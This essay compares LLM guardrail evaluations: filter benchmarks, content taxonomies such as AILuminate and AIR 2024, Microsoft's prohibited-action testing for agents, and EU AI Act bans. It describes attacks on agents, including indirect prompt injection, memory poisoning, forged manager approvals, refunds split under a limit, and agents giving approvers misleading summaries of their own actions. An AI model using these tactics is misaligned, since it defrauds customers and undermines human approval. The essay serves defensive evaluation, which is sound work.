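Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI and so has a commercial interest in the results. The researchers, who finished testing before 10 March 2025, used the same language model on each platform and turned on every relevant filter at its strictest setting. They sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones, chosen because human reviewers had already judged them successful jailbreaks.

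| Platform | Malicious prompts blocked by the input filter | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 of 123 (53%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 112 of 123 (91%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 114 of 123 (93%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) |

Platform 3 caught two more attacks than Platform 2 and blocked 125 more harmless prompts. A deployer who looked only at the attack results would have seen almost no difference between the two. Most of the harmless prompts Platform 3 blocked were mathematics questions. If a furniture shop received 100,000 ordinary messages a month, it would block 600 of them at Platform 2's rate and 13,100 at Platform 3's. The real figures would differ, because few of the shop's customers would send algebra or Python code.

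With the input filters switched off, the output filters blocked only two, one and none of the 123, but in many cases the model had already refused, so there was nothing harmful to block. The output filters' detection rate can't be calculated from these counts without the number of harmful replies the model produced. Filter settings matter just as much in such comparisons. Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* tested several cloud and open-source filters at their default settings, so its results and Unit 42's measure different things even if some of the products are the same.

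The other evaluation comes from a developer, Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the company's filter against attempts to obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier design had checked prompts and replies separately, and some replies looked harmless without their prompts. The new system checks each reply together with its prompt. To save money, a probe of the model's internal activity checks all traffic and sends only about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier for a second check.

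Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The earlier design had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have found three or four, so finding only one is encouraging but could be partly luck. The paper does not give a detection rate for the complete system based on these results. The best probe alone missed about 1.4% of attacks in a fixed collection of about 7,000 past red-team exchanges.

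Cunningham and colleagues ran the system as a shadow deployment on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its verdicts without affecting users. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of these may have been real attacks, so the rate of wrongful blocking could be lower. The researchers compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported a year earlier. However, their own table gives 0.073% for their rebuilt version of the earlier design and 0.036% for a version of the new system without the probe, so the improvement in wrongful blocking is less clear than the comparison with 0.38% suggests.

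The saving in computation is much larger, as the new system needs only 3.5% of what the earlier design did. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the approach, reported that it added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. If the rebuilt version added about the same amount, the new filter adds less than 1%. A general-purpose filter may not do as well, because this one covers a narrow set of subjects that almost no ordinary customer needs answers about.

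Error rates also depend heavily on the test set. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that filters in Meta's Llama Guard family missed 78% to 96% of harmful prompts and blocked almost no harmless ones. In *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 filters, Llama Guard 2 instead blocks large amounts of safe content. The two papers may have used different versions, but a deployer who had read only one of them could be misled about how such a filter behaves. It is safer for deployers to measure both kinds of error on their own traffic.

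### When one vendor supplies the filter and the test

Microsoft sells the filters, the red-teaming service and the evaluators that decide which attacks succeeded as parts of one platform. The filters' four harm categories are also the core content categories in the red-teaming service, and the wording is sometimes nearly identical. For example, the filters and the service both define violence in terms of physical actions intended to "hurt, injure, damage, or kill someone or something" and include descriptions of weapons.

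A good result from this combination shows that the parts agree, but they may agree because they share a definition. Suppose the retailer's agent tells a customer that a tall bookcase does not need to be fixed to the wall. The advice could get a child killed, but it does not meet Microsoft's definition of violent content. The retailer would get a clean report because the filter has no category for the advice, the red-teaming service has no objective that would elicit it, and a grader for violence would pass it.

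*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested filters on cases based on the EU AI Act, and its results suggest how much a filter's categories can leave out. Azure AI Content Safety averaged an F1 score of 0.002 and Bedrock's filter 0.283. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Microsoft did not build Azure's four categories around the Act, so the low score does not mean the filter is bad at detecting hate speech. But a company worried about the Act would have learned very little from testing the filter only on those categories.

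A filter and a grader may wrongly agree because they make the same mistakes within a category, as well as because they share definitions. Suppose the model writes 100 harmful replies and the filter misses 20. A grader that overlooks one harmful reply in five, regardless of what the filter did, would find about 16 of those 20. If the grader instead missed exactly the replies that the filter missed, it would find none of them, and the report would show a perfect score. A real pair would probably be somewhere in between.

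Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence that similar classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. They compared two classifiers that were separate language models with a probe that used the protected model's internal activity. All three learned from similar data, but the two language models' scores were more closely correlated with each other than the probe's scores were with those of the larger language model. Combining the probe with the larger language model also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models. These results concern Anthropic's classifiers and don't show how far Microsoft's filter and grader share their errors, but they are a reason to prefer a grader that works differently from the filter.

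The vendor can fairly reply that when the test and the filter use the same categories, a failure points directly to the setting that needs changing. If violent replies get through at medium severity, an engineer can check the threshold for violence, lower it if necessary, and repeat the test. With an outside list of harms, someone first has to work out which control, if any, corresponds to each failure. In *Part 2* of a series on Microsoft's security blog, pri2agarwalz (2026) makes a related case for the whole platform, matching types of attack on agents to particular Foundry controls and arguing that teams can use these controls without redesigning their systems.

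The reply is convincing for faults that the shared definitions include, and a deployer would be unwise to give up that convenience, but the definitions don't cover dangerous advice about assembling a bookcase. To test for that, the retailer needs some objectives from outside the vendor's list, perhaps drawn from customer complaints and product safety notices, and someone who knows furniture to judge the answers. The retailer can then combine the two approaches. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes a preview feature that lets customers train the filter on their own categories, so the retailer could add one for dangerous assembly advice once its tests had shown the need.

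## Taxonomies of prohibited content

The retailer's dangerous advice about bookcases went unnoticed because neither the tests nor the grader had a category for it. In a run, the software draws test objectives from the entries in a taxonomy of prohibited content, the grader uses their definitions to decide what counts as a failure, and the report has a row for each entry.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, uses its taxonomy to organise prompts, judge replies and report results. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of technology companies, academics and other organisations, publishes the benchmark. The taxonomy divides harmful replies into 12 hazard categories, and the official test has 1,000 prompts for each. A group of language models checks the replies against the category definitions, and the report grades the chatbot from Poor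 to Excellent, overall and by category.

A harm that the taxonomy doesn't list is left out at every stage of red-teaming. Even if a person happens to notice it in a model's reply, the report has no category to count it under.

Sometimes a benchmark's grading rules cover a harm that its prompts are unlikely to elicit. AILuminate's rules for specialised advice forbid a reply that calls a dangerous object categorically safe, so its grader might flag the bookcase advice. But the prompts in that category concern elections, finance, health and law, and would be unlikely to elicit a remark about bookcases.

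A benchmark can also count a failure under the wrong category. AILuminate's annotators mark a reply as violating if it breaks the rule for any category. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the scoring then assumes that the violation belongs to the same category as the prompt. If a privacy prompt draws a hateful reply, the failure counts against the chatbot's privacy score, not its hate score. Reading the replies would reveal the mistake, but MLCommons releases individual results only for the practice versions of the test, not the official one.

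### How the lists are made

Many categories come from usage policies, which list what a developer's customers may not do with its models. These policies regulate people's conduct, so some clauses are hard to test by looking at a model's reply. In 2024, for example, OpenAI prohibited tailored financial advice that no qualified professional had reviewed. A grader who sees only the reply can't tell whether a professional reviewed the advice.

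*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) combines 16 policies from nine developers with eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. The researchers read every line and recorded each risk named. They sorted the risks without language models, which might have invented some. They grouped the 314 specific risks into 45 categories, then 16, then four. The safety benchmark *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) uses this taxonomy.

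The total of 314 depends heavily on the counting method. The researchers paired kinds of privacy violation with types of sensitive data, which produced 72 entries, and kinds of discrimination with protected characteristics, which produced another 60. Together, these pairings make up 42% of the list.

Company policies also reflect what each company sells and where. Only Stability AI, known for its image generators, had a policy that specifically covered non-consensual nudity. No company's policy covered harm to workers' rights and job quality, a category taken from the October 2023 US executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. A taxonomy built from such policies needs regular updating because the policies change. For example, OpenAI's 2024 policy dropped the 2023 version's entries on depicting violence and on military uses.

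An MLCommons working group, open to anyone but made up mainly of researchers and engineers, chose the hazards by consensus. Five of the 12 categories are physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Another five are nonphysical: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy. The other two, specialised advice and sexual content, are "contextual", meaning they are harmful in some applications but not in others. As of June 2026, MLCommons still used these 12 categories, including in its draft benchmark for jailbreaks.

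Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent uses the same four basic categories as the company's filters. For the newer version of Foundry, Microsoft adds protected material (such as copyrighted lyrics), code vulnerability (security flaws in code the model writes), and ungrounded attributes (unsupported guesses about someone's demographics or emotional state). Microsoft's page for the classic version lists only the first four, so customers using different versions can get reports with different categories.

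### Similar names, different rules

Two lists can use similar category names but cover different content. Suppose customers ask the retailer's agent for ideas, and it suggests kitchen furniture to women and desks to men. Microsoft's category of hateful and unfair content includes unequal treatment of social groups, so it could cover this. AILuminate's hate category covers only replies that demean or dehumanise people because of sensitive personal characteristics. MLCommons leaves bias out of AILuminate because detecting it takes a longer context or repeated interactions. Here, a tester would have to compare many conversations to see the pattern.

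The definitions of violence also differ in that Microsoft's is mainly about subject matter, including descriptions of guns and their manufacturers, while AILuminate's is about what the reply does. Under AILuminate's definition, a reply may describe a violent crime but must not enable, encourage or endorse one. If a customer asks about an antique gun cabinet and the agent describes the gunmaker who commissioned it, the reply includes subject matter from Microsoft's category but is acceptable under AILuminate's. Microsoft's graders also assess severity, so they would probably pass the reply too, but only because the description is mild.

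A tool that adopts an existing taxonomy may still define its categories differently. Akka's *Hazard reference*, the documentation for a commercial red-teaming tool, names AILuminate as its primary taxonomy, but its summary of nonviolent crimes includes defamation, which AILuminate treats as a separate category. Readers comparing two reports therefore need the category definitions and the version of the list as well as the category names.

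### Bad financial advice across the lists

Suppose the retailer sells sofas on credit at 30% interest. A customer asks whether to pay £1,200 now or use the credit plan. The agent recommends the plan and falsely says it will cost no more than paying now.

| List | Where this advice fits | When it counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI usage policy, 2024 | Tailored legal, medical or financial advice | No qualified professional reviewed it |
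| Google policy for its Gemma models, 2024 | Unlicensed practice of a profession, or misleading claims of expertise | The agent acts as a financial professional or falsely claims expertise |
| AILuminate | Specialised advice | The reply has no disclaimer |
| AIR 2024 | Advice in heavily regulated industries, and possibly deception or economic harm | The builder of the test decides |
| AI Red Teaming Agent | None of the seven content categories | Never |

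In AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to check whether a reply contains advice and a disclaimer, and to ignore whether the advice is true. The agent's false claim therefore passes if it adds "please check this with a financial adviser", while a correct statement that paying now is cheaper fails if it has no disclaimer. The rule is easy to apply consistently and requires no knowledge of finance, but the retailer learns from a good result only that its agent adds disclaimers.

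In AIR 2024, the same reply could fit under regulated advice or deception. Two testers might categorize it differently and so report different rates for both categories, even if they agreed that the agent had failed. MLCommons (2026) tries to prevent such disagreements in a separate taxonomy of attack methods by requiring every attack to belong to exactly one category. This rule is harder to apply to harms, because one reply can cause several kinds of harm.

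Microsoft's omission may reflect a common division of labour. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, note that practitioners usually separate failures of quality, such as unreliability, from failures of safety, such as help with weapons. Under that division, a false statement about interest is a quality problem, and a team that runs only safety tests would miss it. Microsoft does list financial transactions among the sensitive actions of agents, but the agent in this example only gives advice.

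### Contested harms and unknown users

People disagree about whether some entries describe harms. AIR 2024 includes "subverting state power", which comes from Chinese policies. The paper says that Chinese regulators' efforts to make companies avoid some such risks amount to censorship, and that covering more categories is "not necessarily a good thing". A tester who used the whole list without reviewing it could mark a model down for criticising a government.

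A narrow definition also involves a judgement about values. AILuminate's hate category does not prohibit replies that demean people for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history. A shop's agent that told a customer "You plumbers are all thieves" would pass, though no shop would want it to say that. AIR 2024, by contrast, includes occupation among the 20 characteristics in its entries on discrimination.

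Other replies are harmful only if someone misuses them. AILuminate addresses these partly by limiting the information a reply may contain. If the user has not shown malicious intent, a reply may include general knowledge that a search engine would provide. Even then, it must not enable crime or self-harm by supplying obscure knowledge or turning public facts into a plan.

The line between legitimate and harmful requests is hard to draw in technical subjects. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. Scale AI, which develops AI evaluations, produced it with a US government centre and tested about 30 leading models on it. The models' ratings of how serious a question was differed significantly from the experts'. The models usually answered a question even when they recognised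 that it might have a harmful use. Some of those answers would help a working chemist, so counting every answer as a failure would overstate the number of failures.

Gehrmann and colleagues explain that US law requires brokers to act in the best interest of retail clients but applies a looser standard to dealings with institutions. A recommendation that is acceptable for a pension fund could therefore be unacceptable for an individual retiree, so a test objective for financial advice needs to state who the customer is.

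### How finely to divide the list

A more detailed taxonomy requires more tests. Suppose the retailer can run 1,000 tests, each with a different objective. Divided equally, that is about three for each of AIR 2024's 314 entries, or about 83 for each category in a taxonomy of 12. If all three attacks on an entry fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence and assuming the objectives are a random sample of the possible ones. If all 83 attacks on a category fail, the upper limit is about 3.5%.

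The failure rate for a broad category can obscure a much higher rate in one subject. AILuminate's specialised advice category covers four subjects. If a quarter of the category's 1,000 prompts were about finance, and a chatbot failed 8% of those and none of the others, its failure rate for the category would be 2%. A retailer that sells on credit needs the 8% figure. It makes sense to divide a list finely where the application carries the most risk and to leave the rest in broad categories.

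### A common list or the deployer's own

The main argument for a common taxonomy is that it makes results comparable. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024. It adds that developers who reported safety results generally used a narrow and idiosyncratic selection of benchmarks. A buyer choosing between two models would often have had no common test for comparing them.

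MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026) is a letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It says that auditors in finance have little they can compare, because AI suppliers cite their own evaluations and banks build their own tests. It argues that a shared taxonomy and standard measures would reduce the cost of these checks. MLCommons builds benchmarks, so it has an interest in this proposal, but the problem it describes is real. The letter also recommends limiting any assurance about an agent to a defined setting, with defined permitted and prohibited actions.

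A common list can also set a minimum standard. Ghosh and colleagues intend AILuminate's physical and nonphysical categories as a baseline for all models in all regions, and expect some providers to be stricter. A common list also helps deployers who wouldn't think of every harm themselves. A furniture retailer, for example, might never consider what its agent should say to a customer who mentions suicide in a message about missed payments. MLCommons points out that a personal finance assistant could in theory design a virus on request as well as give bad financial advice, so specialised applications have general risks too.

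A deployer might want its own list because the common one may miss the failures that matter most to its business. Gehrmann and colleagues, most of whom work at the financial data company Bloomberg, wrote a taxonomy for investment and capital markets firms. They tested existing open-source filters on examples from red-teaming in that field, and the filters missed most of the risks in the taxonomy. Bloomberg sells technology to such firms, so it isn't neutral, but general filters also scored low on cases based on the EU AI Act.

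Gehrmann and colleagues also object to AILuminate's disclaimer rule. They accept that it may be a reasonable baseline for a general chatbot provider, but say it may not match the rules for financial firms. A US investment adviser, for instance, may have a legal duty to put the client's interests first, and telling the client to consult a professional is unlikely to satisfy that duty.

A deployer's own list has weaknesses too. The people who overlooked a harm when they designed the system may overlook it again when they write the list. They can also leave out a category in which the system does badly, and an outsider would have trouble noticing. Most deployers should therefore start with a common list and add to it. AILuminate's standard lets users leave out a contextual category that doesn't apply to them, but an official score requires the whole set of prompts.

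Adding an entry takes more than writing a few prompts. Microsoft's July 2025 instructions let users supply their own test objectives for its existing risk categories. If the retailer put its bookcase question under violence, the violence grader would probably pass the dangerous answer. The retailer's violence results would then include an easy pass, and the test would miss the bookcase danger.

The retailer could write a rule on credit in AILuminate's style. An acceptable reply may state the plan's interest rate and total cost. An unacceptable reply recommends borrowing or misstates the cost, with or without a disclaimer. The grader would need the plan's current terms to apply the rule. The retailer should report these results in a separate row, outside the total for the common list, so it can still compare that total with other companies' results.

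## Taxonomies of prohibited actions for agents

A content taxonomy classifies what an agent writes, but an agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable. Suppose a thief persuades a retailer's agent to redirect another customer's £2,000 sofa, and the agent replies, "I've updated your delivery address." No content category could sensibly forbid that reply, because honest customers get it too. The harm comes from the agent's call to the address tool, and a test will cover that call only if someone has listed it as a prohibited action.

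Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on facts that are not in the reply, such as who bought the sofa and whether a manager agreed to the change. A list of prohibited actions therefore needs to state the conditions under which an action is prohibited, as well as name the action.

### Microsoft's three classes

For its AI Red Teaming Agent, Microsoft sorts actions by what must happen before an agent may take them. The examples in the table are Microsoft's.

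| Class | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Facial recognition, emotion inference, social scoring | Never |
| High-risk | Financial transactions, medical decisions | Only after a person authorises it |
| Irreversible | File deletions, system resets | Only after disclosure and confirmation |

Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits and treating them worse because of the score. Microsoft calls both the whole test and its strictest class "prohibited actions", so a failure reported under that name may be an action that the agent could have taken with permission.

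The deployer has to decide whose permission counts. For a refund, it must be a staff member's, since the customer asking for the money would always agree. For deleting an account, the obvious person to ask is the account holder. Asking the account holder guards against a misunderstanding, but not against an impostor who has got into the account and will say yes. So the retailer also needs an identity check, which none of the three rules includes.

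Some actions fit two classes. A large bank transfer, for example, is a financial transaction and may also be irreversible. Microsoft doesn't say which class takes priority, so the cautious choice is to apply both rules.

### From tool descriptions to a verdict

The process starts with the tool descriptions, the short texts that describe each tool to the model. The retailer's engineer specifies the agent and its version, and Microsoft's software drafts a taxonomy for an agent with those tools.

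The draft is a structured file. Microsoft's *TaxonomyCategory interface* gives each category a name, a description, an associated risk category and a set of sub-categories. Microsoft's *TaxonomySubCategory interface* gives each sub-category a name, a description and a true-or-false field called "enabled". This field presumably lets a user switch an entry off, although the reference page describes it as a list of items, which looks like a copying mistake. Neither structure has a dedicated field for a spending limit or an approver's name, so a condition such as "over £50" has to go into the description or a free-form field, where its effect depends on how a language model interprets it.

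A person at the retailer then edits the draft, either in Foundry's setup wizard or directly in the file, and confirms it. The software later evaluates the agent against this confirmed version. If a manager confirms the draft without reading it, Microsoft's template serves as the company's policy in the test.

The software writes the attacks from the confirmed version and sends them unaltered, through a converter, or by indirect prompt injection. For an injection, Microsoft pairs a harmless user question with a made-up email or document containing a placeholder, which the software replaces with an attack aimed at one of the prohibited actions.

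Finally, an evaluator checks whether the agent broke the policy. Microsoft's *Risk and safety evaluators* lists the evaluator's inputs as the user's message, the agent's reply and the tool calls. The evaluator returns only a pass or a fail, so an unauthorised refund of £51 counts the same as one of £5,000. The evaluators for violence and the other basic content categories use a severity scale from 0 to 7.

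As with content, anything missing from the taxonomy is missing from both the attacks and the grading. Suppose an engineer described the address tool as "updates customer details" and didn't mention that it can also change the email address that receives password resets. The draft would probably have no entry for password resets, so the run would not test them. The manager reviewing the draft could add the entry only if they knew what the tool could do.

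The same thing happens when an agent changes. If the retailer adds a sixth tool that issues discount codes, the old taxonomy has no entry for discounts, and a scheduled run that still uses it won't test them. Whenever the tools change, the retailer should have the software draft a new taxonomy, then carry over the edits the retailer made to the old one.

Microsoft recommends running these tests outside production, in an environment with similar resources, such as the retailer's test copy with fictitious customers. Its mock tools return made-up data but don't simulate actions, so an attack that reaches a real deletion tool could delete something.

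### The retailer's five tools

The table shows one way the retailer could apply the three classes, assuming it lets the agent refund up to £50 without approval.

| Tool | Class | Retailer's rule | Tool call that fails the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up orders | Permitted for the customer's own orders; prohibited for anyone else's | Open only the signed-in customer's orders | Opening another customer's order |
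| Change addresses | High-risk once the customer has paid | Staff approve the new address | Redirecting a paid order without approval |
| Issue refunds | Permitted up to £50; high-risk above that; prohibited to a card that did not pay | Staff approve larger refunds; money returns only to the original card | Refunding £200 without approval, or refunding a different card |
| Delete accounts | Irreversible | State what the customer will lose, then get a clear yes | Deleting the account before the customer agrees |
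| Send email | Permitted to the address on the account; irreversible to any other | Show the recipient and text, then get a clear yes | Emailing someone else before the customer agrees |

Each entry describes a particular use of a tool. If the refund tool had only one entry, either every £5 refund would have to go to a manager or the agent could pay out £5,000 alone. None of Microsoft's three examples of prohibited actions matches anything on this list, so the retailer had to write its own absolute bans, such as the ban on refunds to a different card.

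Nobody can recall an email after sending it, so the irreversible class, read literally, would include every message the agent sends. Customers would soon tire of confirming each reply to their own questions. The retailer therefore requires confirmation only for messages to other people, where a mistake could reveal a customer's address or plans.

Strict rules also take up staff time. If 200 customers a week changed the address on a paid order and each approval took three minutes, the retailer's staff would spend ten hours a week on approvals. The retailer might reasonably require approval only for expensive orders and accept the risk on cheap ones.

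The order-lookup rule, as an entry in the action taxonomy, can catch the lookup itself. Microsoft's separate test for leaks of sensitive data looks for text in recognisable formats, such as bank account numbers, so it would probably miss "Your neighbour's sofa arrives on Tuesday morning". A burglar could learn from that sentence when the neighbour will be at home and infer when they may be out.

### Approvals, real and forged

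The tool call that pays a £200 refund looks the same whether or not a manager approved it. If managers approve refunds in a separate staff system, the evaluator's three inputs don't show the approval, and the evaluator could mistake a proper refund for a violation. The retailer can fix this by giving the agent a tool that requests approval and returns a reference number. The evaluator can then check that the request came before the refund.

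An automated run normally has no manager to answer requests. The agent should request approval and stop, so any completed refund above £50 is a failure. This is simple to grade, but it misses cases in which the agent gets an approval and misuses it, for example by paying £180 after a manager agreed to £80. To test for that, the retailer would need a stand-in for the manager that approves some requests and refuses others.

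An attacker may also forge an approval. The customer could write that a manager has already agreed, or send the shop an email that appears to come from one. A model that receives this claim as text cannot reliably check it. The order system can, provided it pays refunds above £50 only when an approval for that order and amount appears in a record that neither customers nor the agent can edit.

Real approvals can fail as well. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reports on twelve months of attacks by the company's AI Red Team on deployed agents. The team exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. Sometimes reviewers had seen so many requests that they approved them by habit. In other cases, the agent judged when to ask for approval, and the team influenced that judgement. The team also reached a harmful result through steps that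 each looked too small to need review.

Microsoft recommends using fixed rules to determine when an agent must ask for approval. It also advises against showing approvers the agent's own account of what it is about to do. For example, a manager might see "small adjustment for a damaged cushion" when the amount in the tool call is £900. If ordinary software generates the summary from the tool call, the manager sees the £900.

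These findings weaken the case for relying on the high-risk class, whose only safeguard is a person's approval. An automated run can show that the agent asks for approval, but not how carefully a tired manager reads a request after reviewing dozens that day. The retailer could test this by adding a few improper requests to the staff's normal queue and counting how many they approve.

### Permitted steps and unlisted harms

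A customer asks an agent for a £45 refund because a cushion is faded, then another £45 for a scratched furniture leg, and keeps asking until the agent has paid six refunds. Each is below the £50 limit, but together they come to £270, which no manager has approved. No single call violates any entry in the taxonomy.

Microsoft's tests are not well suited to finding this. The company's December 2025 documentation describes the prohibited-action tests as single-turn and focused on individual tools. Its May 2026 instructions include a setting for the number of turns, so the software may now be able to make several requests in one conversation. Even then, the evaluator needs a rule that the combined refunds would break.

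The retailer can't list every bad combination of tool calls. Five tools allow 125 sequences of three calls, before counting the different customer orders, amounts and addresses. It is easier to limit the result, for example by requiring approval once refunds on an order total more than £50. The order system can add up the refunds and enforce the limit, even if the customer spreads the requests over several conversations.

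Other harms are missing from the taxonomy because nobody thought of them. Suppose a customer goes on holiday and sets up an automatic reply to every message. The agent treats each reply as a new enquiry and answers it, which triggers another automatic reply. By morning it has sent the customer 3,000 emails. The taxonomy permits them all because they went to the address on the account.

### Listing the permitted actions

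In computer security, the usual alternative to a list of prohibited actions is to list what a program may do and block everything else. This blocks actions that nobody considered, which a list of prohibited actions would let through.

The retailer already has a loose list of this kind. Its agent has no tool to change prices, but its email tool will send any text to any address. A tighter version might let the agent write only to the address on the account and send at most five messages a day about any one order. The daily limit would stop the exchange with the customer's mailbox after five emails, even if the person who set it hadn't considered automatic replies.

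However, the retailer will also block some legitimate requests. A customer who wants an invoice sent to their accountant would have to forward it themselves.

A permitted list is also harder to turn into attacks, because the software needs a specific forbidden action to ask for and the list names only allowed ones. But it makes grading easier, because the grader can fail any call that is not on the list, including one that nobody foresaw. Microsoft's task adherence test works partly this way, since it is designed to check whether the agent used allowed tools and followed the correct steps. It might therefore catch some actions missing from the prohibited-action taxonomy, provided one of its prompts provokes them.

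Neither kind of list deals with the six refunds by itself, because each refund is a permitted action. Both kinds also need a limit on the total.

It makes sense for most deployers to enforce a list of permitted actions in the systems behind the agent and use a list of prohibited actions to direct the tests. For example, an order system would refuse a refund to any card other than the one used for the purchase, even if the agent requested it. The red-teaming tests would still include attempts to obtain such a refund, since engineers make mistakes when they build these checks.

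### Microsoft's disclaimer

Microsoft cautions that its three classes are "illustrative guidance", not a "definitive or exhaustive list" of prohibited practices, and that they do not reflect its own policy or its interpretation of the law. It says organisations remain solely responsible for complying with the laws that apply to them and should consult their own lawyers. Yet it strongly recommends that users not deselect the default prohibited actions it derived from regulation.

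Microsoft disclaims any interpretation of the law but urges customers to keep entries based on it. These positions are compatible if the defaults are a minimum that a deployer keeps and adds to, without treating a pass as evidence of legal compliance. On that reading, the disclaimer is sound advice as well as legal protection for Microsoft.

The published examples do not identify the law behind each entry or where that law applies. A retailer that trades only in Ohio can't tell from the examples whether the entry on emotion inference applies to it, so its lawyers have to work that out.

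A deployer may have good reason to remove an entry from the taxonomy. For example, a text-only agent with no camera or image tool is unlikely to perform facial recognition, so testing for it would mostly add easy passes to the results. But a deployer could also remove an entry because its agent keeps failing the tests for it. Whoever removes an entry should therefore record the reason, and the test report should list the removed entries.

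### The defaults and the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, lists the practices the Act bans outright. In its disclaimer, Microsoft names the Act but not Article 5. The link to Article 5 is inferred from the examples, since facial recognition, emotion inference and social scoring are all subjects of its bans.

The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act are narrower than Microsoft's short labels suggest. The article forbids inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also forbids building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures of faces, and most police use of live remote biometric identification in public places. It does not forbid unlocking a phone with a face. Microsoft describes the class as "universally banned", which overstates both the scope of these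 rules and the number of countries that have them. Treating the labels as absolute bans is simpler and usually safe when testing a shop's agent, but it would wrongly fail a lawful medical product.

Article 5 bans companies from selling, supplying or using certain AI systems, whereas a red-teaming run records what an agent did in particular conversations. Neither a single prohibited call nor a run without any is therefore enough to establish whether a company complied with the law.

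An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, recently added two practices to the list in Article 5. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* now counts ten banned practices, eight in force since February 2025 and two that apply from December 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, dates the law's adoption to 8 July 2026 and its entry into force to 27 July. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the two new bans took effect on 2 December.

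Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the text of two new bans in the AI Act. The first covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The second covers AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the second ban allows certain defences under national law.

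Microsoft's published examples include neither practice. They date from December 2025, seven months before the EU adopted the amendment, so the omission is weak evidence about the current defaults. The May 2026 instructions explain how to generate a taxonomy but don't list its entries. A deployer can generate a new draft for its own agent, check it for the two bans, and should add them if they are missing.

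The retailer's current agent doesn't handle images, but the retailer might add a tool that shows how a sofa would look in a photograph of the customer's living room. Some of those photographs will include people, and someone may ask the agent to show them undressed. The legal ban depends on consent, which the agent has no good way to verify, so the retailer would do better to prohibit the action altogether. It would also need another way to test the images the tool produces, because Microsoft's service supports only text-based scenarios.

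The Commission's final guidelines may clarify how the bans apply to a general editing tool that someone misuses. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027. Companies that break the bans already face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and Jarovsky adds that the higher figure applies.

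### How agents come to fail

A prohibited-action taxonomy lists results that a deployer wants to prevent, while a failure-mode taxonomy lists the ways an agent can go wrong, which helps testers choose attacks and engineers choose repairs. For example, an agent might redirect a sofa delivery because of a plausible lie in the chat, an instruction hidden in an email or a corrupted tool. The same rule prohibits the redirection in all three cases, but each cause needs a different repair.

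Microsoft's AI Red Team published a taxonomy of failures in AI agents in April 2025. According to *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team catalogued failures it had found in the company's own agents and then consulted other groups within Microsoft. Some of the failures were new to agents, such as one agent impersonating another. Others were older problems that agents made worse, including indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information or instructions in what an agent remembers between conversations.

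The team revised the list in June 2026, adding seven failure modes after a year of attacking working systems. Agents had also changed in the meantime. Many now connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and Microsoft counts 99 security flaws published in 2025 for MCP-related software.

| New failure mode | What happens | Possible example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
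| Supply chain compromise | A component from outside brings in instructions that change the agent's behaviour | A parcel-tracking plugin contains such instructions |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that resemble part of the task change the agent's aim | A supplier's document on returns steers the agent towards accepting all of them |
| Trust escalation between agents | An agent claims permissions it lacks, and another agent believes it | A returns agent claims a manager's authority |
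| Visual attack | An agent that operates a screen follows content that looks harmless to people | None, because this agent does not operate a screen |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps | A customer mentions an invented refund promise and relies on it later |
| MCP or plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust built into the connection to tools | One tool provider overrides another's instructions |
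| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | The agent tells a customer that refunds up to £50 need no approval |

Capability disclosure shows why a deployer needs both kinds of list. Telling a customer about the £50 limit breaks none of the retailer's rules on actions, but someone planning six refunds of £45 needs to know that limit. Microsoft reports that many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on such details, which the team often got just by asking.

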